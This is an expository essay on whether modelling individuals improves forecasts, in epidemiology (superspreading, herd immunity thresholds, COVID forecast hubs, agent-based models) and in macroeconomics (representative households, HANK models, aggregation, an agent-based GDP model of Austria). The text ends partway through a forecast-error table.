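Variation also affects which controls work best. Suppose R0 is 3, k is 0.16, and officials can halve transmission. If they halve everybody's infectiousness, there is a 90% chance that a single case won't start an epidemic. If they completely isolate a random half of all cases and leave the others alone, the chance is 95%. The average case infects 1.5 people under either policy, so an equation that contains only the average gives the same result for both. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues likewise found that controls aimed at individuals did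 better than controls spread over the whole population.

None of this requires simulating individuals, because one extra parameter, k, describes the variation. The variation also stops mattering for predicting whether an epidemic will start once there are many cases. With k = 0.16, ten independent cases have a 93% chance of starting one.

The parameter k doesn't describe where infections happen. Korf, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Missing Transmission Chain Information in Agent-Based Models*, simulated an outbreak in a restaurant and then followed the virus for ten days through a city district of 1,000 people. One version of the model started with the diners who had caught the virus. The other started with the same number of infections but assigned them to guests at random. By day ten, the random version had produced 46% more infections when two households shared each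 table, and 17% more when up to four did. In two workplaces, the excess was 9% and 41%, with the larger figure where teams mixed less. Infections scattered over many households reach more susceptible relatives than infections concentrated in a few. Health departments often know how many cases an outbreak caused but not who infected whom, so including households and workplaces in an agent-based model doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

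### How many people must be immune

The *herd immunity threshold* is the share of people who must be immune for an epidemic to shrink without restrictions. If a random share h of the population is immune, each case infects R0 × (1 − h) others. This falls to 1 when

h = 1 − 1/R0

For an R0 of 2.5, the herd immunity threshold is 60% if immunity is distributed at random. But infection reaches sociable people first, and their immunity prevents more transmission than other people's.

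*A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity* (Britton, Ball and Trapman, 2020) shows how large this effect might be. Its model divides a population into six age groups, using survey data on who meets whom, and then divides each age group by activity. Half of each group has a normal number of contacts, a quarter has half as many and a quarter has twice as many. Restrictions reduce all contacts by the same proportion during the first wave and then end. The threshold is the smallest share of the population that must be infected in the first wave to prevent a second.

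| Population | R0 = 2 | R0 = 2.5 | R0 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Age groups | 46% | 56% | 63% |
| Activity groups | 38% | 46% | 53% |
| Both | 35% | 43% | 49% |

The result for activity groups is simple enough to reproduce by hand. High-activity people are a quarter of the population, but they initially account for 64% of transmission, because they are both likelier to catch the virus and likelier to pass it on. People with normal activity account for 32% and those with low activity for 4%. By the time the virus has infected 70% of the first class, 45% of the second and 26% of the third, transmission has fallen to

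0.64 × 0.30 + 0.32 × 0.55 + 0.04 × 0.74 = 0.40

of its initial level. Each case then infects 2.5 × 0.40 = 1 other person, although only 46% of the population is immune. Vaccinating people at random would still require 60%, because it wouldn't reach the most active people first.

Britton and colleagues call the 43% figure an illustration, not a best estimate, because they chose the activity levels arbitrarily. Age groups alone, which many epidemic models already had, lower the threshold by only four percentage points, so a modeler who divides people by age but not by activity could miss most of the effect. In the model, stricter restrictions can also lead to more infections in total. In one scenario, severe measures from mid-March to the end of June left so many people susceptible that a large second wave followed, and more people caught the virus overall than under moderate measures. Lifting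 restrictions gradually can avoid this.

Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2 lowers the herd immunity*, let people vary continuously. If they differ in exposure, meaning how many contacts they have, the threshold is approximately

H = 1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + 2v²))

where v is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of exposure divided by its mean. If people differ only in how easily they catch the virus, v² replaces 2v². Differences in exposure have the larger effect because people with many contacts also spread the virus more.

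Fitting the model to daily deaths in England and Scotland up to February 2021 gave thresholds of 25% to 29%, compared with 63% to 67% if everyone was alike. The estimated v for exposure was 1.12. The three activity classes in the model of Britton and colleagues have a v of only 0.48. With that v and R0 = 2.5, the formula gives 46%, which matches their calculation. The two estimates therefore differ mainly because the models include different amounts of variation. Using continuous variation instead of three classes makes almost no difference here.

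The continuous model is also no harder to run than the SEIR equations. It raises the susceptible share of the population to a power, much as Zachreson and colleagues did to imitate Australian households. That power is 1 if everyone is alike and 1 + 2v² if exposure varies, which is about 3.5 with the British estimate. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023) show in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold* that, for modeling purposes, variable susceptibility is equivalent to treating a fixed share of the population as immune from the start. They add that the variation is almost impossible to measure.

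The low estimates of the herd immunity threshold are weak because deaths can fall when the most exposed people are already immune or when everyone is being careful, and death counts alone can't distinguish the two. When Gomes and colleagues used only the first wave, up to July 2020, they had to assume how quickly contacts had recovered after the lockdown. If contacts had stayed low, the estimated threshold was 34% (95% range 25% to 57%). If contacts were on course to return to normal within 120 days, it was 15% (12% to 17%), because more immunity was then needed in the model to explain why deaths kept falling.

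Models with individual variation fitted the deaths much better than the model without it, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. They also projected waves after the end of restrictions that were at most about a tenth as large. All the models predicted too many deaths after February 2021, as Gomes and colleagues expected, because Britain was vaccinating its population and these versions left vaccination out. Those months therefore weren't a clean out-of-sample test.

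### What the later waves showed

New York City and Chicago provided an early test of whether the first wave had left lasting protection. In *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021) used hospital data and deaths to directly estimate the power to which the susceptible share is raised, and found that it was between four and five during the first wave. They then modeled dropping every restriction in both cities on June 15, 2020. Equations that treated everyone alike predicted a second wave with about 35,000 more deaths in New York and 12,800 in Chicago. Equations with a power of five predicted no second wave in either city.

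Neither city had a second wave that summer, but the test was lenient because people continued to wear masks and keep their distance. Second waves began in both cities in late fall.

Tkachenko and colleagues explain both outcomes by separating lasting differences between people from temporary ones. Someone who goes to several parties in March is likely to catch the virus that month and pass it on, so the first wave removes the people who are most active at the time. By October, some of them are staying at home and others have taken their place. Based on studies of face-to-face contact, Tkachenko's team put the power for lasting differences at about two. With R0 = 2.5, a power of 4.5 gives a threshold of 18%, and a power of two gives 37%. New York could therefore have passed the temporary threshold without reaching the lasting one.

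This also connects the herd immunity estimates to superspreading. Many superspreaders may just have happened to be in a crowded room while contagious, and their immunity does little to prevent an outbreak in the next crowded room. A group model with fixed activity classes would miss this. An agent-based model could represent it by letting each person's habits change, but Tkachenko and colleagues used equations in which part of the protection fades over time.

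The Brazilian city of Manaus had a much larger first wave. *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon* estimated that 76% of its people had caught the virus by October 2020. The standard equations predict 89% to 94% for an unrestricted epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 to 3. Variation between people could explain why the estimate is lower than predicted, but so could restrictions and caution.

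If the estimate is right, Manaus had passed every threshold mentioned so far. Yet a second wave began in November and killed more people than the first, according to *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting of SARS-CoV-2* (Wei, Musa and colleagues, 2022). That wave coincided with the arrival of Gamma, a more contagious variant. Of 238 repeat blood donors, between 8 and 33 had probably been infected twice. Iquitos in Peru also had a second peak after about 70% of its people had shown signs of infection. *COVID‐19 in Latin America and the Caribbean* suggests fading immunity or new variants as likely reasons, but notes that antibodies to dengue may have inflated the infection estimates for both cities.

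The classical formula and its refinements all assume that people stay immune and that the virus stays the same, so more detail about who meets whom would not have solved this problem. For Manaus, a simple model that included reinfection and a new variant could have been more useful than a detailed household simulation that left both out.

### The forecasting contests

The largest test against real data began in April 2020. Every week, research groups sent predictions of deaths, and later of cases and hospital admissions, to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The Hub combined these predictions into a single forecast, called an *ensemble*, which for most of the pandemic was their median. It also published a baseline that repeated the latest observed number, with a range of uncertainty based on past weekly changes.

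*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 27 models that regularly predicted deaths. About two thirds were more accurate than the baseline, including compartment models and purely statistical ones. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate, while the accuracy of individual models varied widely by place and time. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

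Predicting cases was harder. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, ensembles again did best, and most models beat the baseline. But as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half. In September 2021, the Hub removed case forecasts beyond one week and hospitalization forecasts beyond two weeks from its main ensemble because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

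These results provide little evidence about the value of individual detail, because almost none of the models that Cramer and colleagues scored simulated individuals. Agent-based models were uncommon elsewhere too. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* covers 105 models, of which 35 were compartmental and only eight were agent-based. In a fair test, teams would submit forecasts every week from matched models with and without individuals. Missing weeks can distort the comparison. As *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance* explains, scores tend to look better when there are few cases, so forecasters need to compare methods on the same dates.

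*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* compared each team with a similar baseline, a model that predicted the same number of cases or deaths as in the past week. It concentrated on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, since policy changes could quickly make longer ones obsolete. The ensemble performed well but did not clearly beat the best individual models.

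Simulated outbreaks allow a more controlled comparison. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* used Covasim, an agent-based model of COVID-19, to generate a wide range of epidemics, then tested how well 14 methods forecast hospital admissions one and two weeks ahead. Each method was the best at some point and the worst at another. A Bayesian regression, which doesn't track who infects whom, tended to rank higher than most. Even when contacts between individuals produce every case, recent totals can contain much of the information needed for a two-week forecast.

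### The cost of simulating a city

Agent-based models were rare in weekly forecasting partly because they take so much computing time. *ABM-UDE* reports that CityCOVID, the Chicago model, takes about 100 processor-hours for a 70-day run and 129 for a 90-day run. The time varies with the setup. The calibration described earlier averaged only 13 core-hours per run, but its 32,000 runs took 420,000 core-hours in total, far more computing than a county health department could do each week.

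Better software and larger computers have reduced the waiting time. Loimos, a simulator that also appears in *ABM-UDE*, simulated 200 days for about 35 million people in California in 42 seconds on 4,096 processor cores, or about 48 core-hours. A group with access to a supercomputer can therefore manage a single run, but calibration is harder because it can take thousands of such runs.

Differentiable agent-based models are meant to reduce the computation needed for calibration. In an ordinary simulation, a person is either infected or not, and a tiny change in a parameter can flip the result or do nothing. A differentiable model replaces these jumps with smooth approximations. The computer can then calculate how each parameter affects the error and adjust all the parameters together, instead of trying thousands of combinations.

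*DEpiABS* (Gao, Li and An, 2026) applied this method to simulated people who decide each day whether to stay at home, work, shop or go to the hospital, depending on their symptoms, savings and supplies. The paper reports simulating a million people for 30 days in under 1.5 seconds, compared with under ten seconds for GradABM, an earlier differentiable model, and under a minute for Covasim. The model is faster partly because it simulates a small population and scales up the results by a factor of up to 2,000. The SIR equations, which are the SEIR equations without the exposed stage, take less than a second.

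DEpiABS was modestly more accurate than GradABM. It reduced the average forecast error from 0.97 to 0.92 for COVID-19 deaths and from 0.41 to 0.32 for flu-like illness, without the additional data that GradABM uses. The error measure is the normal deviation, which usually means the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the observed values. On that definition, a forecast of no deaths at all would score 1, so 0.92 would be only slightly better. The comparison is also between two agent-based models, so it supports the new design but doesn't show that modeling individuals is more accurate than using a compartment model or repeating last week's number.

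### Replacing people with equations

Another approach is to run the detailed simulation in advance and train a faster model to imitate it. *ABM-UDE* keeps compartment equations but uses a small neural network to set the contact rate. It trains the network on the average output of ExaEpi, an agent-based simulator. A 90-day forecast then takes 20 to 35 seconds on an ordinary computer, about 1/10,000 of the 100 processor-hours cited for CityCOVID.

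The best training method had an average squared error of 3.0, compared with 13.1 for the simplest. These errors were measured against the simulation, not a real epidemic. The test also used only one scenario, an 89-day outbreak in a single well-mixed region with a policy change on day 49. Ordinary equations already do well in well-mixed populations. Such a model is meant to let hospitals compare many policies overnight, but a network trained on one policy may not predict another. Rahmandad and Sterman's refitted equations had that problem, since they matched past outbreaks closely but misjudged the effect of reducing contacts.

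A *hybrid model* simulates individuals only where they seem most useful. *Integrating Agent-Based and Compartmental Models for Infectious Disease Modeling* (Bostanci and Conrad, 2025) describes earlier hybrids that start with agents and switch to equations once infections pass a threshold. The extinction calculation supports this approach. With k = 0.16 and R0 = 3, the transmission chains from twenty independent cases have less than a 1% chance of all dying out, so after that point there is little reason to simulate individuals just to find out whether an epidemic will occur.

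But switching to ordinary equations also discards the record of who has caught the virus, so the equations will overestimate the rest of the epidemic if sociable people caught it first. Raising the susceptible share to a power could correct for this, but the modeler would need to know which power to use. In an Irish version of the hybrid, the settings that saved the most computing time could make estimates of the outbreak's length and final size less accurate.

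Bostanci and Conrad divided space instead of time. In their simplified model, agents moved through one part of a region and equations represented the rest. This reduced the amount of computation, and the results were most reliable when the agents moved at random, which is an assumption built into the equations. When the agents gathered around a central point, the timing and shape of the peak depended on where the boundary lay. Crossing the boundary also causes errors, because the equations track only totals. A person who enters the equation area loses their individual history, and the model has to generate a new person when someone comes back.

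## Household differences in models of the whole economy

Households in economic models plan ahead, which makes them harder to simulate than people catching a virus. How much a household spends today depends on the wages and interest rates it expects, and those depend on what all the other households do. For decades, most economists avoided this problem by modeling all households as one. Models with many different households often predict national totals similar to those of a single-household model, and one forecast consumption much worse in a test on American data. Models with many households are more useful for predicting whom a policy helps and what happens when a government gives money to only some households.

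### One household for everyone

A *representative household* is an imaginary household that stands for all the households in an economy. It earns and spends the national total and makes the best plan it can for the future. Under a common assumption about its preferences, its plan follows the rule

C_next / C_now = β(1 + r)

where C is spending, r is the interest rate after inflation, and β is the weight the household gives to next year relative to this year. If β is 1/1.02 and the interest rate is 2%, spending stays level. If the rate falls to 1% for a year, saving pays less, so the household spends about 1% more this year than next. Violante notes in *What have we learned from HANK models, thus far?* that central banks' models typically had either one such household or very few types.

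Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this simplification is unjustified and usually misleading, because a group of sensible people may not behave like any single sensible person. Suppose that some households buy only bread and the others buy only wine, both at $1. If the bread buyers have $80 and the wine buyers have $20, they buy 80 loaves and 20 bottles. If a tax change swaps their incomes, they buy 20 loaves and 80 bottles. Prices and total income have not changed, so a single person with stable tastes would have no reason to buy anything different.

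A representative household that matches the population today may therefore react differently from the population to a new policy. Kirman points out that it may even prefer one of two policies when every real household prefers the other. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv show that a single agent's preferences can rarely represent those of a whole population. For this to be possible, each person's utility must, among other conditions, be linear in what they receive, so that a tenth loaf of bread is worth as much to them as the first.

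### Forecasting from average wealth

These objections don't show how large the error is in practice. In 1998, the economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith studied this in a simulated economy where all households start out identical. The economy switches at random between good times, with 4% unemployment, and bad times, with 10%. Households lose and find jobs, can't insure themselves against unemployment, and can save only by owning some of the economy's capital (machines and buildings). They build up or run down their wealth depending on their luck with jobs.

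To decide how much to save, a household must forecast wages and interest rates, which depend on the total amount of capital. But next quarter's capital is the sum of what everyone saves, so an exact forecast requires the whole distribution of wealth. Krusell and Smith let households use a much simpler rule, which predicts average capital K from its current value:

log K_next = A + B log K

The numbers A and B take one pair of values in good times and another in bad times. Krusell and Smith guessed these values, worked out the best saving plan for households that believed the rule, and simulated thousands of households following that plan. They then fitted the rule to the simulated averages and repeated the process with the new values until they stopped changing.

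The final rule was log K_next = 0.095 + 0.962 log K in good times and log K_next = 0.085 + 0.965 log K in bad times. Starting from 11.5 units of capital, these predict 11.53 units next quarter in good times and 11.49 in bad times. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that the rule's R² is above 0.9999 and calls the mean a nearly sufficient statistic. Economists call this result *approximate aggregation*. The R² measures how well households predict their own simulated economy, not how well the model predicts a real one. A high R² is also easier to reach than it looks, because capital changes so little in a quarter.

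The rule works because most capital belongs to households that nearly meet a condition like Gorman's. Whether rich or very rich, they might keep about $98 of an extra $100 for next quarter. Households with almost no wealth spend much more of any extra money, but they own very little of the capital. Suppose they own 1% of it and would keep $50 of an extra $100. If a tenth of their wealth passed to richer households, next quarter's capital would rise by only about 0.05%, which is 0.1% × (0.98 − 0.50).

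Poor households account for much more of the economy's spending than of its wealth, so averaging is riskier for predicting consumption than for predicting capital. Krusell and Smith also tried a version in which some households were more patient than others, which produced a more realistic gap between rich and poor. Average capital still predicted future capital well, but replacing everyone with a single household planning far ahead no longer reproduced the behavior of total consumption.

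Average wealth can also be the wrong thing to track. In a Huggett economy, named after the economist Mark Huggett, households save in bonds whose total amount is fixed. Average wealth never changes, so it can't help forecast the interest rate, which depends on who wants to borrow and who wants to lend. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* that the organizers of a comparison of solution methods, published in 2010, asked teams to solve both Krusell and Smith's economy and a Huggett economy with nationwide shocks. No team solved the Huggett economy, and the organizers dropped it.

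### The same payment to different households

A household's *marginal propensity to consume*, or MPC, is the share of a small amount of extra income that it spends within a given period. Suppose a government gives $1,000 to each of a million households, or $1 billion in all. Consumption rises by $900 million if the money goes to households that spend 90% of it, but by only $100 million if it goes to households that spend 10%.

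An aggregate model that used the two groups' average MPC of 50% would predict $500 million in extra spending no matter who received the money. That is correct if the groups share the money equally, but off by $400 million if either group gets it all. A model with the representative household described earlier would usually be further off, because that household would spread a one-time payment over its endless future and spend only about 2% of it, or $20 million, a year.

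The gap widens as the money circulates, because one household's spending is another's income. If the two groups share this new income equally, they spend half of it, then half of the income that spending generates, and so on. These rounds double the initial effect on spending, to $1.8 billion for the first payment and $200 million for the second. If 70% of the new income goes to the group with the high MPC, households spend 66% of it, and the first payment raises total spending by about $2.6 billion. This arithmetic assumes that firms can meet the demand without raising prices and that taxes and interest rates stay the same.

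*Heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian* (HANK) models build such differences into the whole economy. "New Keynesian" means that firms are slow to change their prices, so they respond to higher demand partly by producing more and hiring workers. Households have uncertain incomes and different amounts of wealth, and they can borrow only up to a limit. Those at the limit are *hand-to-mouth*, meaning they spend whatever they receive and have an MPC of one.

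In *Monetary Policy According to HANK* (2018), Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante used a HANK model to study how a cut in interest rates raises consumption. Lower rates raise consumption directly by making saving less attractive, and indirectly because firms hire to meet the extra demand and workers then spend their higher incomes. Direct effects made up only about a fifth of the total in this model, compared with nearly all of it in models with a representative household.

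The payment example helps explain the difference. Suppose a rate cut directly raises spending by D, and households spend a share m of the income this creates. Total spending then rises by

D / (1 − m)

and the direct effect is a share 1 − m of the total. That is 98% if m is 2%, as for the representative household, but only half if m is 50%. The HANK model also includes influences that this formula leaves out, such as what the government does with the money it saves when interest on its debt falls. A representative household and a HANK model could predict the same rise in consumption, but the HANK forecast depends much more on predicting jobs, wages and government budgets correctly.

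### How many kinds of household a model needs

A few types of household can often replace the whole distribution. Debortoli and Galí (2025), in *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations*, built three HANK models of increasing complexity and, for each, looked for a simple model that gave similar national totals.

| Households in the HANK model | Simple model with similar totals |
|---|---|
| Never reach their borrowing limit and can't sell their stocks | One representative household |
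| Sometimes reach the limit and can't sell their stocks | Two types, one of them hand-to-mouth |
| Sometimes reach the limit and can sell stocks at a cost | As above, but with hand-to-mouth households divided into poor and wealthy |

The wealthy hand-to-mouth households own stocks but have little cash, so a rise in their dividends doesn't immediately become money they can spend.

The standard two-type model did not work well for the second case. It left out the extra money that hand-to-mouth households with debts have to spend when interest rates fall, and how much more these households depend on wages than on profits. Debortoli and Galí fixed this by giving the hand-to-mouth type a constant debt, lower productivity and a small share of the stocks. They knew what to add because they had studied the detailed model, much as Zachreson and colleagues used a simulation of 23 million Australians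 to correct a simpler epidemic model.

Most of these comparisons held the interest rate fixed after shocks to the economy. When Debortoli and Galí instead let the central bank raise rates in response to inflation, the models' totals became much more alike. If household differences make demand stronger, prices start to rise, and the central bank raises rates until demand weakens again. If the central bank allows no change in inflation, household differences have no effect on total output. This result depends partly on Debortoli and Galí's choice to keep household differences from affecting what firms can produce.

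### A forecasting test on American data

In *Estimating HANK for Central Banks*, Acharya, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed to be the first out-of-sample test of a HANK model. They compared a HANK model by Christian Bayer, Benjamin Born and Ralph Luetticke with the 2007 Smets-Wouters model, which has a representative household. Smets-Wouters was a strong baseline because models of its kind became popular at central banks by forecasting about as well as purely statistical methods.

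For each of the 80 quarters from 2000 to 2019, Acharya and colleagues estimated both models on data up to that quarter and forecast up to seven quarters ahead. The HANK model's typical errors for consumption growth were about twice as large as those of Smets-Wouters at short and long horizons, and six times as large four quarters ahead. Its forecasts of output growth were also much worse, because consumption is the largest part of output. The two models forecast investment about equally well at short horizons, but the HANK model did worse at medium ones. Their forecasts of inflation were similarly accurate at all horizons.

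The consumption result was especially disappointing because the two kinds of model differ mainly in that HANK adds up the spending of many households instead of using a single household's plan. Acharya and colleagues also estimated the HANK model with and without data on inequality, including the income and wealth shares of the richest 10%, and the forecast errors were almost identical.

However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of household differences, because the two models also differ in other ways. Bayer, Born and Luetticke had also built a representative-household version of their own model, which fitted the same seven national data series worse than the HANK version did. Those two versions are more closely matched, but the comparison covers their fit to the data, not their forecasts in this test.

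Acharya and colleagues suspect that the HANK model did badly partly because estimating it takes so much computation. Its creators fixed 17 parameters in advance, including how patient households are and how often they can sell illiquid assets, because changing such values requires recalculating the long-run distribution of wealth. Economists had also spent about a decade improving representative-household models. Some of those models' accuracy comes from assuming that people are slow to change their spending habits, which may be hard to build into a HANK model.

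Even the estimated parameters were uncertain. Two estimation methods, applied to the full period, gave average values of 0.79 and 3.53 for the cost of adjusting investment, and their 80% ranges did not overlap. Acharya and colleagues could not feasibly run the repeated estimations needed to settle which was right, so they tried both in the forecasts and reported mainly the more accurate one. They describe their findings as preliminary, and another HANK model might do better.

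### Who gains and who loses

A model can forecast total consumption well without showing how the change is distributed across households, which may be what a government most needs to know. If total consumption rises by 1%, every household may be spending 1% more, or the richest may be spending much more while the poorest cut back. A model with a single representative household can't distinguish these cases.

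In *Tradeoffs for the Poor, Divine Coincidence for the Rich*, Del Negro, Diagne and colleagues (2025) used an estimated HANK model to study how policies against inflation affect households with different amounts of wealth. In their model, changes in demand cause most of the fluctuations in rich households' consumption. When demand falls, spending and inflation fall together, so a central bank that stabilizes inflation also stabilizes the spending of the rich. Poor households face a tradeoff between stable inflation and stable consumption. A model with one representative household would miss this conflict, but a HANK model's results still need to be tested, for example against records of what rich and poor households spent.

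Modeling household differences can also improve a forecast of the total when a policy moves income between people with different MPCs, as in the payment example. In an ordinary quarter, the distribution of income may change too slowly to matter much, which could explain why the inequality data added so little to the forecasts. But the average MPC could be badly misleading for a payment to low-income families. A group model with a measured MPC for each income class might predict the first round of spending well enough without simulating every household's finances.

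### What households know about future prices

Most HANK models assume *rational expectations*, meaning that households' forecasts match the model's predictions, apart from events nobody could foresee. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), Moll, who helped write the 2018 HANK study, argues that this assumption is implausible. To forecast interest rates, a family choosing a mortgage would have to forecast how wealth will be distributed among all other households. Even a simplified description of that distribution might contain 100,000 numbers, and economists with powerful computers struggle with the calculation.

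The family can't forecast interest rates from today's rate alone, because the same rate can arise from different distributions of wealth. Two economies with the same rate may differ in how many households are close to their borrowing limits, so their rates may change differently from then on. Krusell and Smith's shortcut, in which households forecast interest rates from average wealth, makes the problem easier, but Moll doubts that people do this either. He argues that it would be more realistic to let households forecast prices directly.

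The assumption also limits what economists can predict. In many HANK models, they avoid the full calculation by treating a shock's effect as proportional to its size. This can work for small changes, but it rules out the feedback that turns a bank's losses into a financial crisis. Moll suggests that more realistic expectations could make such crises easier to model, and that waves of optimism and pessimism may help cause them.

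Economists traditionally defend rational expectations on the grounds that they prevent modelers from choosing whatever beliefs suit their results. Rational expectations also make beliefs respond to policy. If a central bank changed its inflation target and the households in a model kept expecting the old rate, the model could badly mispredict the effect. Moll accepts this concern and proposes that any replacement should be easier to compute, agree with surveys of what people expect, and let expectations change when policy does.

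Yang, Moll and colleagues modeled households that base their decisions on their own circumstances and current prices. They simulated the economy many times, adjusting the households' spending rule to improve their average lifetime well-being. This method solved Krusell and Smith's economy in 55 seconds, the Huggett economy in about 75 seconds, and a HANK model in about three minutes.

In Krusell and Smith's economy, the results closely matched those with rational expectations, and letting households remember past prices made little difference. These results support Moll's view that households can do well without knowing the distribution of wealth. But they also suggest that assuming rational expectations, though unrealistic, did little harm to predictions of that economy. Yang and colleagues don't present their method as a realistic account of how people learn, so it doesn't yet meet Moll's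 requirement that expectations agree with the evidence.

Moll would still assume that households and firms make the best choices they can given their beliefs, and that prices adjust until supply equals demand. Agent-based models of the economy, which some economists have used to forecast GDP, typically drop these assumptions along with rational expectations.

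## Forecasting GDP from simulated firms and households

In *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (1960), the economists Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches reported two cases in which one equation for a total had more explanatory power than separate equations for its parts (recounted in Zellner 2009, *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*). Many of their colleagues thought aggregation was bad, since data on individual firms contain everything in the totals and more.

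Economists can now simulate every person and company in a country. The first such model to compete with standard forecasting methods simulated Austria and predicted GDP about as well as an equation with a single variable. A later model of 38 countries did better with far fewer agents. One successful forecast of the pandemic recession came from a model of industries instead of individuals. Much of the predictive value so far seems to come from economic accounts and the links between industries.

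### One equation or eight

One of the 1960 cases concerned investment by eight American corporations, including General Motors, US Steel and Goodyear. Kleiber and Zeileis (2010) trace the history of these data, which cover 1935 to 1954, in *The Grunfeld Data at 50*. Each firm had its own equation:

investment = a + b × market value + c × stock of plant and equipment

The rival was a single equation of the same form for the eight firms' totals. It had three coefficients to estimate instead of 24.

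Totals are often easier to explain than their parts, because firms' fortunes rise and fall together while many of their individual quirks cancel out. Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, credit Grunfeld and Griliches with first noticing this "synchronization" effect. If the market values of N firms each have variance s² and an average correlation of r, the variance of their total is

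N × s² × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

With eight firms and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the variance of total investment is 36 times that of one firm's investment. If the errors in the firms' equations are independent, the variance of their sum is only eight times that of a single error. An equation that explains half the variation in each firm's investment would then explain 89% of the variation in the total. Adding up eight separate forecasts brings the same benefit, so a high R² for the total isn't a reason to use a single equation.

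A single equation for total investment can forecast better than separate equations for each company if the separate equations leave something out. Suppose that company A invests 15% of the combined value of companies A and B, and company B invests 5% of it, because both respond to conditions in the whole industry. When each company is worth $100 million, A invests $30 million and B invests $10 million. A forecaster who looked only at each company's own value would put A's investment rate at 30% and B's at 10%. If A's value then rose to $120 million, the forecaster would predict total investment of $46 million. A single equation that sets total investment at 20% of combined value would give the correct total, $44 million. The separate forecasts are $3 million too high for A and $1 million too low for B, so the errors only partly cancel. If every separate equation leaves out an approaching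 recession, the errors all have the same sign and don't cancel.

The original evidence is shaky, however. Kleiber and Zeileis found that Grunfeld's totals for the eight firms did not match the sums of the firms' own figures, and they could not reproduce his regression for the total. Welsch and Kuh also see little reason to aggregate when a researcher has nearly all the individual data and wants to estimate coefficients. They think totals are most useful when the alternative is data on only a few firms.

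A larger test, *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models* (Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse, 1989), compared separate equations for British industries with a single equation for their total. The single equation was marginally better at predicting the total for 23 manufacturing industries, but the separate equations were much better for all 40 industries in the economy. This makes sense if manufacturers resemble one another more than they resemble farms or banks.

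Separate equations can also help when some parts of an economy recover faster than others. Pesaran and Chudik (2014), in *Aggregation in large dynamic panels*, recall Clive Granger's finding that a total can behave differently over time from its parts. Suppose that half of all firms keep 90% of a shock from one quarter to the next and the other half keep 50%. After one quarter, 70% of the total shock remains. A forecaster who assumed that 70% would survive every quarter would expect about 6% to be left after two years, but the true figure is 22%, nearly all of it in the half that recovers more slowly. Using one equation for each half is enough to fix this error.

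### An agent for every Austrian

*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulates Austria at full scale. For the last quarter of 2010, the model contains 4.73 million economically active people, 4.13 million inactive people and about 611,000 firms. Census data supply the number of people, and business registers supply the number of firms in each industry. *Input–output tables*, which record what every industry buys from every other, are used to set the inputs each industry needs for production. Average tax rates come from government accounts. The model covers 62 of the 64 industries in the official classification, leaving out two with almost no output in Austria.

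Each simulated quarter begins with expectations. All firms and households fit the same equation to past GDP:

log GDP next quarter = α × log GDP this quarter + β

They use a similar equation for inflation, and they re-estimate both as new data arrive. The simulation then adds random shocks to these expectations and to exports, imports, government spending, and euro-area growth and inflation.

Firms use expected growth and inflation to decide how much to produce and what to charge. They apply for loans, which the bank refuses if the firm has too much debt or the bank has too little capital. Firms then take turns, in random order, hiring from the available workers. They need inputs in fixed proportions, so a carmaker with enough workers for 100 cars but only enough steel for 80 makes 80.

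Next, customers buy goods, again in random order. They are more likely to visit large firms and firms with low prices. If demand exceeds supply, some customers can't spend their whole budget, and if supply exceeds demand, some firms keep unsold stock. At the end of the quarter, the simulation updates everyone's accounts, so that each payment leaves one account and enters another. A firm whose debts exceed its assets goes bankrupt. Its workers and suppliers can lose income, and its unpaid loans reduce what the bank can lend next quarter.

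The model has nearly nine million people but less variety than one might expect. Everyone uses the same equations to form expectations. Households have different sources of income, but they all devote the same share of it to consumption, about 94% in the 2010 version. The model therefore lacks the differences in spending that matter so much in HANK models. Firms differ in size, but those in the same industry have the same output per worker.

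### Four rival forecasts

Poledna and colleagues started the model from each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each start, and used the average as the forecast. They compared it with four other kinds of model:

- An *autoregression* (AR) predicts a variable from its own past. The version here predicts next quarter's GDP growth from this quarter's.
- A *vector autoregression* (VAR) predicts several variables together, each from the recent values of all of them. With eight variables, this one has 72 coefficients.
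- A *vector error correction model* (VECM) is a VAR that also includes long-run relationships. If two series that normally move together drift apart, it predicts that they will move back toward each other.
- A *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model derives its forecasts from households and firms that plan ahead. This one adapts the Smets-Wouters model to Austria and the rest of the euro area.

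The table gives each model's typical error in forecasting GDP, in percent, calculated from the results Poledna and colleagues report. The typical error here is the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Quarters ahead | Agent-based | AR | VAR | VECM | DSGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
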